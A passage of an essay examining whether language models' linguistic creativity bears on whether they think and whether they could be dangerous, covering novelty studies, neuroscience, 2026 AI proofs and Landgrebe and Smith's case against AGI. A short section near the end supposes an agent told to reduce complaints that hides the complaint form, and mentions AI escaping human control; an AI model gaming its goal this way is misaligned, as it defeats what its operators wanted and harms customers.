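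If this explanation is right, models are especially likely to memorize famous books, because copies and quotations of them are all over the web. But models can also memorize text that they don't normally reproduce. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers deliberately tried to extract training data and recovered text that had occurred in it only once.

Memorization matters for copyright and privacy, but it does little to support premise 3. Memorizing some text doesn't prevent a model from producing new sentences, just as an actor who knows *Hamlet* by heart can still hold a conversation. Memorization does make a model's successes harder to interpret, as in the tests of composition.

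### Being new and apt together

Many psychologists and philosophers say a creative product must be valuable as well as new, which rules out original nonsense. Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Creativity in AI*, call this the standard definition. They add that some theorists also require intention, because movements of the earth's crust can produce original and valuable diamonds without being creative. The intention requirement resembles Carchidi's demand for freedom from stimuli.

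Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, put newness and value into one score. If o is the share of n-grams that are new and q is a quality rating between 0 and 1, the score is

2oq / (o + q).

A text with o = 0.9 and q = 0.1 scores 0.18, while a text with 0.5 on both scores 0.5, so strange but worthless text scores low.

They used this score to study *temperature*, a setting that makes improbable tokens more or less likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. At higher temperatures, a 7-billion-parameter model called OLMo produced more new sequences. Its score rose at first, but then fell as the quality dropped and the text stopped making sense.

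Further training improved both quantities. In single lines of poetry, 71% of the five-token sequences written by the version of OLMo trained to follow instructions were new, compared with 41% for the original model and 36% for the human lines in the dataset. Its lines were rated 0.62 for quality, almost the same as the 0.63 for the human lines. It did much worse than humans at solving practical problems with everyday objects, where its solutions were rated 0.62 and the human ones 0.91. GPT-4o gave the ratings, which agreed only moderately with people's.

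Lu and colleagues had found the opposite, that further training lowered the Creativity Index by 30%. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest the results differ because Lu's team used general web text as the reference, while their own study searched OLMo's actual training data. But they could compare only one pair of models. The drop Lu's team found also shrank to 9% when close paraphrases counted as matches, so the training seems to have changed the models' wording more than their content.

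In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether n-gram novelty measures creativity. They had 26 professional writers closely read 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 passages that two OLMo models wrote from summaries of the same stories. The writers gave 8,618 ratings of short expressions. An expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed original.

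Expressions with higher n-gram novelty were more likely to count as creative, but in the most novel quarter, raters did not call the expression creative about 91% of the time. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty. One writer admired the human-written line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", although its word sequences are fairly common. In a passage by GPT-5, someone prays in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is certainly new but did not fit the passage.

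Novel expressions in the human passages fitted their context as well as familiar ones did. But in passages by the newer and larger OLMo model, the odds that an expression fitted its context fell by almost 40% with each standard deviation increase in novelty.

Saakyan and colleagues then tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 on five passages each. The odds that a rater would call an expression creative were about half as high for these models as for the human text, and no better than for the OLMo models. This is the best evidence here for premise 3, because it tests whether language is both new and fitting. But the sample was small, most people could not write fiction for the *New Yorker* either, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models.

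A sentence can be new and fitting without containing a valuable idea. Ismayilzada and colleagues distinguish ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Almost everyone has ideas of the first kind, but neither kind requires unusual wording. Because even a historic discovery can be described in plain language, results such as new mathematical proofs are far better evidence of valuable ideas than n-gram counts.

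### New words

Models that build words from fragments can also produce words missing from their training data. GPT-2 produced "IKEA-ness" and "Swissified". McCoy and colleagues checked its new words by hand and found that 96% were well formed, compared with 99% of the new words in human text. They also found that 94% were grammatical in their sentences, compared with 97% for human text. GPT-2 was worse at meaning. For example, it described a device as weighing 1,240 pounds or 735 kilograms, though 1,240 pounds is about 562 kilograms.

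A word that looks new may not be new to a model. Psychologists have taken children's errors such as "becomed" as proof that children apply a rule, assuming that they have never heard the word. That assumption isn't safe for GPT-2, because its training data contained the incorrect regular past tense of all 92 basic irregular English verbs.

A speaker can form a new word by rule or by analogy. Someone who turns "selfish" into "selfishness" may follow a rule that adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness", or may remember "foolishness" and do the same. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) tests whether rules or analogy better describe how GPT-J, an open model also trained on the Pile, forms words.

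They invented 200 adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and confirmed that neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them occurred in the Pile. They then checked whether GPT-J gave a higher probability to the noun ending in "-ity" or the one ending in "-ness". For comparison, they fitted two simpler programs to the Pile's vocabulary. One derives rules from pairs of words. The other stores the words and picks the ending whose examples have the greatest total similarity to the new adjective.

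Regular endings could not separate the two explanations. Both programs always chose "-ness" after "-ish" and "-ity" after "-able", and GPT-J nearly always did the same. Adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" were more useful, because English forms nouns from them with both "-ness" and "-ity".

| Adjective ending | Best rule program's agreement with GPT-J | Best analogy program's agreement with GPT-J |
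|---|---|---|
| -able | 89% | 89% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 66% | 69% |
| -ous | 66% | 70% |

The invented word "pepulative" shows how analogy works. Among adjectives ending in "-lative", 88 have a noun in "-ity" and only 27 in "-ness", which favours "pepulativity". But "manipulative" is especially similar to "pepulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". GPT-J favoured "pepulativeness", as did the analogy program when it counted every occurrence of a word.

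Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy and not by rules, even for the regular endings. The table alone is weak support, since the difference for "-ive" was not statistically significant. Their better evidence is that GPT-J was always more confident about nouns that occurred often in its training data. A rule that adds "-ness" to any adjective in "-ish" should work equally well for common and rare words. This result shows that GPT-J stores individual words, but a network could store words and also have a rule.

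Earlier research had also explained people's choices between "-ity" and "-ness" by analogy, so using analogy would not set language models apart from people. The difference Hofmann and colleagues found is that people seem to generalize from how many different words follow a pattern, while GPT-J gives more weight to words that occur more often.

Twenty-two native speakers judged the invented adjectives. The analogy program that counted each word once matched the majority's choice for 76% of the "-ive" words and 64% of the "-ous" words. GPT-4 matched it for only 44% and 40%, which is worse than chance. GPT-4 still produced possible English words, so it was creative enough here, but it didn't form new words the way most people do.

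In *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025) gave 24 students and 24 models (a few of them the same model with different settings) the same creativity test, in which they invented words and metaphors. The models averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students averaged 0.48. The best model, from DeepSeek, scored 0.64, and the best student scored 0.56.

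The small difference was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that models are more creative than people. The students were not native speakers of English, and the scoring tool was built on GPT-4. One of the tool's three criteria favored longer answers. One student's answers differed most from everyone else's and included "LLMoron" for a person completely dependent on chatbots, but that student got only a middling score.

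When Dinu and colleagues read the answers, they noticed that the models mostly followed the usual patterns of word formation, as in "botdependent", while the students more often departed from them for effect, as in "scrollish", which attaches "-ish" to a verb. The linguist Geoffrey Sampson calls the first kind of creativity *fixed* and the second *extending*. Chomsky's account of language concerns the fixed kind, in which people use settled rules in endlessly varied ways. By this informal comparison, then, the models were better at the kind that matters more to premise 1.

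### Similar answers from different models

A model's answers can each be new and fitting but monotonous as a group. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey". When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

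Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river cliché still appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers about time. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve subjects they tested, and the other answers included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers.

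Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to how Jiang and colleagues judged similarity. Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and that is naturally very low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. They found that 20–32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, since two descriptions of a phone case, for example, will resemble each other whatever they say about it. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

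Neither study collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river. A fair comparison would need many people, because one person asked the same question fifty times would remember their earlier answers. Dinu's test allows a rough comparison. In a ranking of all 48 participants by how much their answers differed from everyone else's, the top half contained 15 students and 9 models. This suggests that people's answers are somewhat more varied, but not that models all answer alike.

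The sameness of models' answers is slight evidence against their being "stimulus-free", even in the weak sense, because it means that the prompt narrows their answers considerably. But this sameness may be more a default than a fixed limit. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, although Lu's requests for boldness had barely changed how much of ChatGPT's wording was new. The experiments with temperature also showed that greater variety doesn't guarantee quality.

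## From language to thought

Language models write mostly new sentences and follow most of English grammar, although they don't learn it the way children do. Whether this bears on thought depends on premise 2, which holds that real thought requires the creative capacity of human speech, or at least that this capacity is the mark of real thought. People who rely on this premise seldom define "real thought", and the argument changes with the definition.

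### Four meanings of "real thought"

If real thought means conscious thought, premise 4 is very hard to defend, because its defenders have to show that a system without inner experience cannot achieve much. The requirement that creativity be intentional raises a similar issue. Its defenders argue that someone who knocks over some paints and accidentally makes a beautiful picture isn't creative. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, reject this requirement. They accept that generative AI has no conscious intentions, but they treat creativity as an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things. This also fits the paint example, since the person was only lucky and has no such ability. Readers who keep the requirement can refuse to call a machine creative, but that doesn't make its products any less new or valuable.

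Chomsky and his co-authors define thinking as explaining why things happen and knowing what would happen if circumstances were different. This definition makes premise 4 more plausible, because a system that couldn't do these things would be badly handicapped in science. But it also means that premise 3 would be false if a model could explain something.

"Real thought" can also mean the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Premise 4 is strongest under this meaning, since a system that cannot solve new problems is unlikely to outwit anyone. Premise 2 becomes a claim about human psychology that researchers can test by studying people who have lost language.

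The last meaning is thinking as humans do, which models probably don't. A brain-imaging study reported in Dolan's *Human brains track who did what to whom* (2026) suggests that models organize meaning differently from people when it depends on word order, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also explains why AI does not think or reason as humans do.

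But different processes can reach the same result. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s by searching far more positions than a person could consider. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, recalls that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon allowed for both human-like processes and brute force. Rapaport places language models towards the brute-force end. He adds that we could describe the brain as a system for firing neurons, just as critics describe a language model as a system for stitching words together. Neither description shows whether the system thinks. If real thought means human-like thought, premise 3 is easy to defend, but premise 4 has little support.

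### Thinking without language

Neuroscience offers the best evidence on whether human thought requires language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review this evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* and conclude that thought does not require language.

The argument starts from the *language network*, a set of connected brain areas in the left hemisphere that people use to understand and produce language. Researchers locate it in each person by scanning the brain during a language task and a similar task without language, then finding the areas that are more active during the first. These areas respond most to sentences, less to lists of words, and least to lists of invented words such as "blunker". They respond to writing and sign language as well as speech, so they process more than sounds.

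Once researchers have found a person's language network, they can give that person other tasks. The network stays largely inactive during arithmetic, formal logic, working memory tests, reading computer code and working out what someone else believes. Instead, the *multiple demand network* responds to difficult problems of many kinds, including mathematics and code, and the *theory of mind network* responds to reasoning about other people.

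Brain damage provides a more direct test of whether thought requires language. People with severe aphasia have lost much of their ability to use language, usually after a stroke. Some of them can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way around and understand what other people think. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reports that people with global aphasia, the most extensive form, keep only a small set of words yet can play chess. Patients who can still reason after losing language are counterexamples to the claim that thought requires it. Other patients lose both abilities, but a stroke can damage neighbouring brain areas at the same time, so these cases don't show that reasoning depends on language.

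These patients had language for decades before their strokes, so they may have needed it to learn to think. Some deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign grow up for years with little or no language, which harms many aspects of their cognition. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, they can still learn mathematics, follow chains of causes and acquire rich knowledge of the world, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. Words do seem to help children learn. In some experiments, children did better at comparing sizes when researchers called the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby".

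People can also use language well without reasoning well. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have varying degrees of intellectual disability, but their ability to handle word meanings and sentence structure is largely intact. Some people with brain damage have trouble solving problems but speak normally.

This evidence counts against the stronger version of premise 2, at least if real thought means solving problems or explaining causes. It counts less against the version in which creative speech is only a mark of thought. The example of Williams syndrome shows that fluent conversation is a poor guide to how well someone reasons, and reasoning is what matters for what AI systems can do. It doesn't show that fluent conversation can occur without any thought, because someone with Williams syndrome who chats freely is certainly thinking.

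Jeffrey Watumull, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, rejects Fedorenko's view. *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* (Watumull, 2024) argues that language creates thoughts as well as expressing them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. Chomsky has long argued that the ambiguity of language counts against communication as its purpose, since an ambiguous signal can mislead a listener. Fedorenko and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from ambiguity. They argue that our thoughts do not seem ambiguous to us, so a system designed for thinking should not be ambiguous either. Ambiguity is useful in communication, because speakers can reuse short words and listeners can usually work out the meaning from context.

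The researchers who studied these patients checked that the patients had lost words and grammar, not just the ability to speak or hear. This is evidence against the possible Chomskyan objection that aphasia damages only the outward use of language and leaves an inner system of language intact. A defender of Chomsky could still suppose that a deeper system for combining ideas survives elsewhere in the brain, and may be right, since the patients evidently do combine ideas. But this system would be working in people who cannot form or understand a sentence, so a machine's sentences would be poor evidence of whether the machine had such a system.

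### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues applied the same separation to language models. *Formal competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing to use "are" rather than "is" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep". *Functional competence* is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on abilities not specific to language, including reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

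The distinction helps avoid two mistakes. One is assuming that a system good at language must be good at thinking, which led people in the 1960s to credit the very simple chatbot ELIZA with intelligence. The other is assuming that a system bad at thinking must be bad at language. The 2023 essay comes close to this mistake when it suggests that programs may well misread an English sentence because they cannot explain the rules of syntax.

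Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly reached human level in formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. For example, models could use the pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax was better, they could have trouble inferring that the semantics was too. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but did poorly with three-digit ones.

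These failures are out of date, but the explanation for them still matters. Mahowald and colleagues argued that learning to predict words is enough for formal competence but not necessarily for functional competence, which often needed further training or added tools. They did not conclude that language models could never reason. People convey much of what they know through language, so a model can learn some of it from text, and the paper leaves open how much.

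It also suggests that models may need separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, as the brain has. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether existing models already separate them. The brain shows that separate mechanisms can work, but not that every capable system must have them.

### Two sceptical arguments that conflict

Benjamin Riley's 2025 essay in *The Verge* cited Fedorenko's findings to argue against forecasts of human-level AI. Riley argued that people who lose their language can still think, but a language model without language would have nothing left. He added, as Slashdot's summary notes, that people create knowledge when they are dissatisfied with existing ways of describing the world. In his view, a model has no reason to become dissatisfied with its data, so it can only recycle what people already know.

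Riley and the authors of the 2023 essay reach similar conclusions about language models, but for incompatible reasons.

| | Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull | Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought | Depends on language | Is largely independent of language |
| Language models | Lack the human capacity for language | Are good models of language |
| Why the models don't think | They lack what thought requires | Language is all they have |

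On Riley's view, premise 2 is false, and a model's mistakes in grammar or conversation are weak evidence about whether it can think. If Chomsky and his co-authors are right, evidence that a model has mastered grammar is also some evidence that it thinks, and Riley cannot dismiss that evidence. A sceptic therefore has to choose between the two arguments.

A sceptic might reply that the models fail either way. Either thought depends on language, which models don't really have, or it doesn't, and their fluency proves nothing. But the second half of this reply is weaker than it seems. Let T be the claim that a system thinks and L the claim that it has mastered language. If T and L are independent, then

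P(T | L) = P(T).

Learning that a system is fluent should then neither raise nor lower our estimate of how likely it is to think. To show that a language model cannot think, Riley needs further evidence about what the model has learned.

### What text contains besides grammar

The name "language model" describes what the network predicts, but it does not limit what the network can learn in order to predict it. Suppose the training text contains "17 × 24 = 408". Grammar allows any number after the equals sign. If we treat the answer as a single token, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the 900 three-digit numbers receives a penalty of −log(1/900), or about 6.8. A model that can multiply and gives 408 a probability of 0.99 receives a penalty of about 0.01. Training therefore pushes the network towards multiplication, although earlier models' trouble with long multiplication shows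 that they learned it imperfectly.

A model could memorize some sums, but there are 8.1 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers, which favors learning how to add. Predicting the next word well in chess games, legal arguments and computer programs also takes more than grammar. Training that rewards only correct answers pushes a model further in this direction, because answers that merely sound right don't score well.

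Fedorenko's own evidence helps explain why Riley's argument fails. The human brain processes mathematics and computer code outside its language network, but the training data of language models contains a lot of both. Much of what a language model learns from is therefore not language, judged by how the brain processes it. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley, also disputes that these findings about the brain rule out thought in systems built on language.

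Ordinary prose contains knowledge too. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2026), Lupyan and colleagues describe language as a store of abstractions built up over many generations. They argue that a powerful enough learner can recover a compressed model of the world from it, including many of the causal structures behind human thought. This fits the evidence from deaf children, since language may be an excellent source of things to reason about even if reasoning doesn't require it.

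Text leaves some things out. Riley gives the example of riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a description. Mahowald and colleagues note that people seldom write down what everyone already knows. These gaps could hold back robots and cause odd mistakes about everyday life. They matter much less in mathematics, where people write down most of what they know.

### The 2023 essay's test

The 2023 essay illustrates its own test of thought with someone letting go of an apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation, which the essay calls "thinking," adds a cause and a claim about what would otherwise have happened: "The apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity."

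According to the essay, a thinker must also be able to tell what is possible from what is impossible, to criticize its own conjectures, and to express ideas that are improbable but insightful. The essay claims that language models cannot do the first of these, and that their deepest flaw is their inability to say "what is not the case and what could and could not be the case".

A chatbot's answer about the apple would prove little, since physics textbooks contain the explanation. A fair test requires an explanation that nobody has written down. New mathematical proofs meet part of this requirement. A proof establishes what must be true and what cannot be, and a model that solves an open problem cannot have copied the solution. But mathematics has no physical causes, so a proof cannot show that a model understands why apples fall.

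### Three mathematical results from 2026

One result concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Among n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős knew that a grid of points gives slightly more than n such pairs when n is large. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the maximum stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

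An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in 2026 by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) pairs for arbitrarily large n. Erdős had thought this impossible. If ε were 0.1, for example, a million points could have about four million such pairs, and the ratio of pairs to points would keep growing with n. The result fits the essay's phrase "improbable but insightful" quite well. It also counts against Riley's claim that a model can only recycle accepted ideas, because the model contradicted one.

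In September, OpenAI published a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that a smooth outside force can make the fluid's speed in the equations become infinite. *Live Science* reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

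The novelty of the method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents deserve less credit for the idea, though they still carried out a proof that nobody had published.

The result also raises the question of whether the flow could still break down without the outside force, a counterfactual like the one the essay asks about the apple. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that it can, produced with a great deal of help from AI. Because people and AI worked on it together, the proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, but AI did help answer the sort of question that the essay considers beyond such programs.

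The third result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns a function whose zeros, the points where it equals zero, govern how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis places all the zeros that matter on a single line. The proof establishes that the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never off by more than roughly √x × log x. *AI and Human Self-Understanding* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) links to a report that the AI proof is 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

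These proofs refute the claim that such systems cannot tell the possible from the impossible, at least in mathematics. A defender of the essay might answer that the proof-checking program does this, but that program only accepts or rejects the candidates the models produce. If a proof had 1,000 steps and ten plausible choices at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours have about 3.2 billion seconds between them, far too few to find the proof by trying candidates blindly, so the models must have been very good at recognizing which steps were promising.

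It is less clear whether the proofs explain anything. Mathematicians distinguish proofs that show why a theorem is true from proofs that show only that it is true. A proof 17 million lines long could easily be the second kind for any human reader. The record is therefore stronger evidence of flexible problem solving than of explanation in the essay's full sense, and it is no evidence of inner experience.

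### Who sets the goals

*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* gives the sceptic's best reply. It calls the Erdős result "productive, but unfree", meaning that the result shows productivity without Carchidi's freedom from stimuli. People chose the problem, started the model and decided what would count as success. The paper adds that the disproof probably took several runs.

This is a reasonable description of who set the goal, but human mathematicians also work on other people's questions. Grigori Perelman proved a conjecture that Henri Poincaré posed about a century earlier, and nobody thinks less of Perelman's reasoning because Poincaré chose the question. If thought means solving problems or finding explanations, it doesn't matter who set the problem. The reply works only if a system must choose its own goals to really think, and the author accepts that a system without this freedom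 could still make discoveries.

A single correct proof refutes the claim that a system cannot find one, even if the system needed several runs. Mathematicians also discard failed attempts. But failed runs matter for judging how reliable a model is, and companies have more reason to publish their successes than their failures.

A more substantial version of the reply is that asking good questions is a large part of thinking. The mathematician Portegies says in Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration* that AI is very good at solving problems by applying ideas from one field to another, but has much more difficulty developing new theories. If that remains true, models will lack an important part of mathematical thought. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medallist who has joined Google DeepMind, doubts that it will. According to Plus Magazine, he suggested in a lecture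 that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. This is a forecast by someone who now works for an AI company, but one could test it by looking for a concept that a model introduced unprompted and that mathematicians then found worth using.

### Solving and understanding

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about AI. They accept that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics, but object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark (text in Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, says the declaration reflects growing alarm among mathematicians.

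The Fields medallists see solving problems as a way to reach conceptual understanding and a rough measure of it. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report from 第一财经, summarizes their reasoning. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea or method. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until students could learn it from a textbook. If companies produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems stops being a good measure of understanding. The medallists also worry about students, who develop their abilities by working on problems.

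The declaration concerns what people gain from mathematics, so it does not support a sceptic's claim that the models solve problems without thinking. The medallists allow that AI may produce correct and original ideas, but argue that these ideas will not come alive unless mathematicians develop them. Similarly, Collas (2026) quotes an older statement that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. By that standard, even a brilliant human proof would fall short if its author died before explaining it to anyone. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI makes a similar distinction in The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*, saying that people may soon be able to outsource thinking but will still have to understand for themselves.

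Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objects that standards of understanding change. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he mentions the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof was written by many people and runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects that interpreting an AI's proof may also take many mathematicians. His example shows that mathematicians already accept some results that no individual fully understands. The worry about speed remains, though, because mathematicians had decades to work through that classification.

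The medallists' distinction suggests a harder test of machines than producing another proof. Someone who understands a theorem can usually shorten its proof, explain the main idea to a student, and say which steps would fail if one of the assumptions were weaker. That last ability is like knowing that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. If a model could turn the 17 million lines about Riemann's hypothesis into an argument that a graduate student could follow, and correctly predict where that argument would fail under different assumptions, it would be hard to say what kind of explanation the model still lacked.

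## From thought to danger

A proof can be valid even if the system that produced it doesn't understand it. Likewise, a program that leaks a medical record does harm whether or not it has thoughts. Premise 4 says that a system without real thought cannot have the abilities that would make AI dangerous, or will not have them soon. Anyone who defends this premise has to name an ability that danger requires and explain why a machine could not have it without thinking.

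### The abilities that danger requires

Arguments for AI risk mostly rely on planning over many steps, persuasion, skill with software (including hacking), research ability, and the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. The argument from language supports premise 4 only if some of these require human-like linguistic creativity, meaning speech that is at once unbounded, stimulus-free and appropriate.

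Long plans require a system to combine known steps in new ways and to catch its own mistakes. The experiments on composition are relevant because a network that gets worse as problems get deeper will also plan badly over long stretches, unless a harness or repeated votes make up for it. Freedom from stimuli would not help, since an agent that dropped its task for an unrelated topic would be a worse planner. Planning does not require language either, since chess programs plan without it.

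Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, have caused expensive damage since the 1980s, though they can't hold a conversation. Finding new weaknesses in a program takes much more skill, but programmers write in formal languages with explicit rules, and the human brain processes these languages mostly outside its language network.

Research can also succeed without conversation. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* lists AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, among its examples of what AI has achieved through productivity alone. Two of AlphaFold2's developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the system.

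Persuasion usually requires language, but the persuader's aim can come from someone else. A professional canvasser argues for a cause that an employer chose, yet has to vary the words to fit whatever the person at the door says.

A machine can pursue an unintended goal without inventing a purpose of its own. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce customer complaints, and the agent makes the complaint form harder to find. It has followed the instruction but not done what the company wanted. Lack of freedom may even make this worse, because a machine impelled to act cannot hold back.

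These abilities depend to varying degrees on productivity and on fitting the situation, and language models have a good deal of both. None depends on freedom from stimuli, the part of linguistic creativity that models most plausibly lack.

### A mathematical case against general AI

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) give the fullest argument for premise 4 in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. They use AGI to mean AI that at least equals human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do.

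The core argument of this second edition is the same as in the first, where Landgrebe and Smith gave it in labelled steps, shortened here:

- A1: AGI requires technology whose intelligence is at least comparable to that of human beings.
- A2: The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system) in software.
- B1: Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
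- B2: Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3: The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- C: AGI is therefore impossible.

They then apply this argument to the "Singularity", the point after which AI would develop irreversibly and beyond human control. To get there, an AI would have to engineer a machine more intelligent than itself and, at least early on, persuade people to help. In their view only an AGI could do this, so the Singularity is impossible too.

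They mean "impossible" literally. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say the obstacle lies in mathematics itself, as with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

Weather and the stock market are examples of complex systems. The parts and boundaries of such systems change, outside energy keeps them from settling down, and their past averages are a poor guide to their future. They are also chaotic, so small errors in a forecast grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, an error of 0.1% becomes as large as the quantity itself after about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days.

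Landgrebe and Smith think that conversation is complex in the same way. For example, they say the right length of a pause before a reply depends on whether the setting is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on the other person's social standing, and on whether that person has just looked at a phone. They conclude that no collection of past conversations could adequately train a machine. They also consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, which makes their book an especially direct version of the argument from language. According to a description of the second edition, the book's arguments apply to models such as ChatGPT, and Landgrebe and Smith regard AI systems as "pieces of mathematics, which cannot think, feel, or will".

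### Gaps in the proof

The critics mainly dispute B2, that nobody can model a complex system well enough, and A2, that emulation is the only way to AGI. On B2, Landgrebe and Smith claim that no mathematical method for modelling complex systems can exist. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that their evidence shows only that nobody currently knows one. They say that a solution would take discoveries even more far-reaching than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never be possible. These are reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't amount to a proof of impossibility like Turing's proof about the halting problem.

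A2 is even weaker. Rapaport compares it to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who observed that people can fly without understanding feathers. Landgrebe and Smith say they considered and rejected other strategies, but their definition counts a system as AGI if it copes with the world as well as people do, however it works inside.

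Rapaport also accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding a perfect model. He points out that human drivers are imperfect, so a self-driving car doesn't need the certainty of a mathematical proof to be as safe as they are. This is partly unfair to the book, since Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, describes its requirement as predictions accurate enough for the task at hand. The dispute is then about how much accuracy a task needs, and for some tasks a rough approximation is plainly enough. Simon mentions NASA's recent space missions, which succeeded although exact solutions are unavailable even for the motion of three bodies that attract one another.

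Simon also questions the claim that people cope with complex systems and computers cannot. It is unclear whether individuals cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and imperfect computer models are the best tools anyone has for dealing with hurricanes. If rough models are enough for coping, a computer can have them. If they are not, people don't cope either, and a machine could match human intelligence without coping with such systems.

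He also distinguishes copying a particular system from building another of the same type. A program can generate realistic hurricanes even if nobody can predict exactly where a particular hurricane will reach land. Similarly, an engineer who wanted to upload one person's mind might need a model that predicts what that person will do, but an engineer who wanted an intelligent machine would need only some system with human-level intelligence. Language models already illustrate the difference, since they can answer a question sensibly without predicting what any particular person would have answered.

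Simon takes the book seriously and agrees with it about the limits of AI systems at the time, but he ends his review with "I am still afraid".

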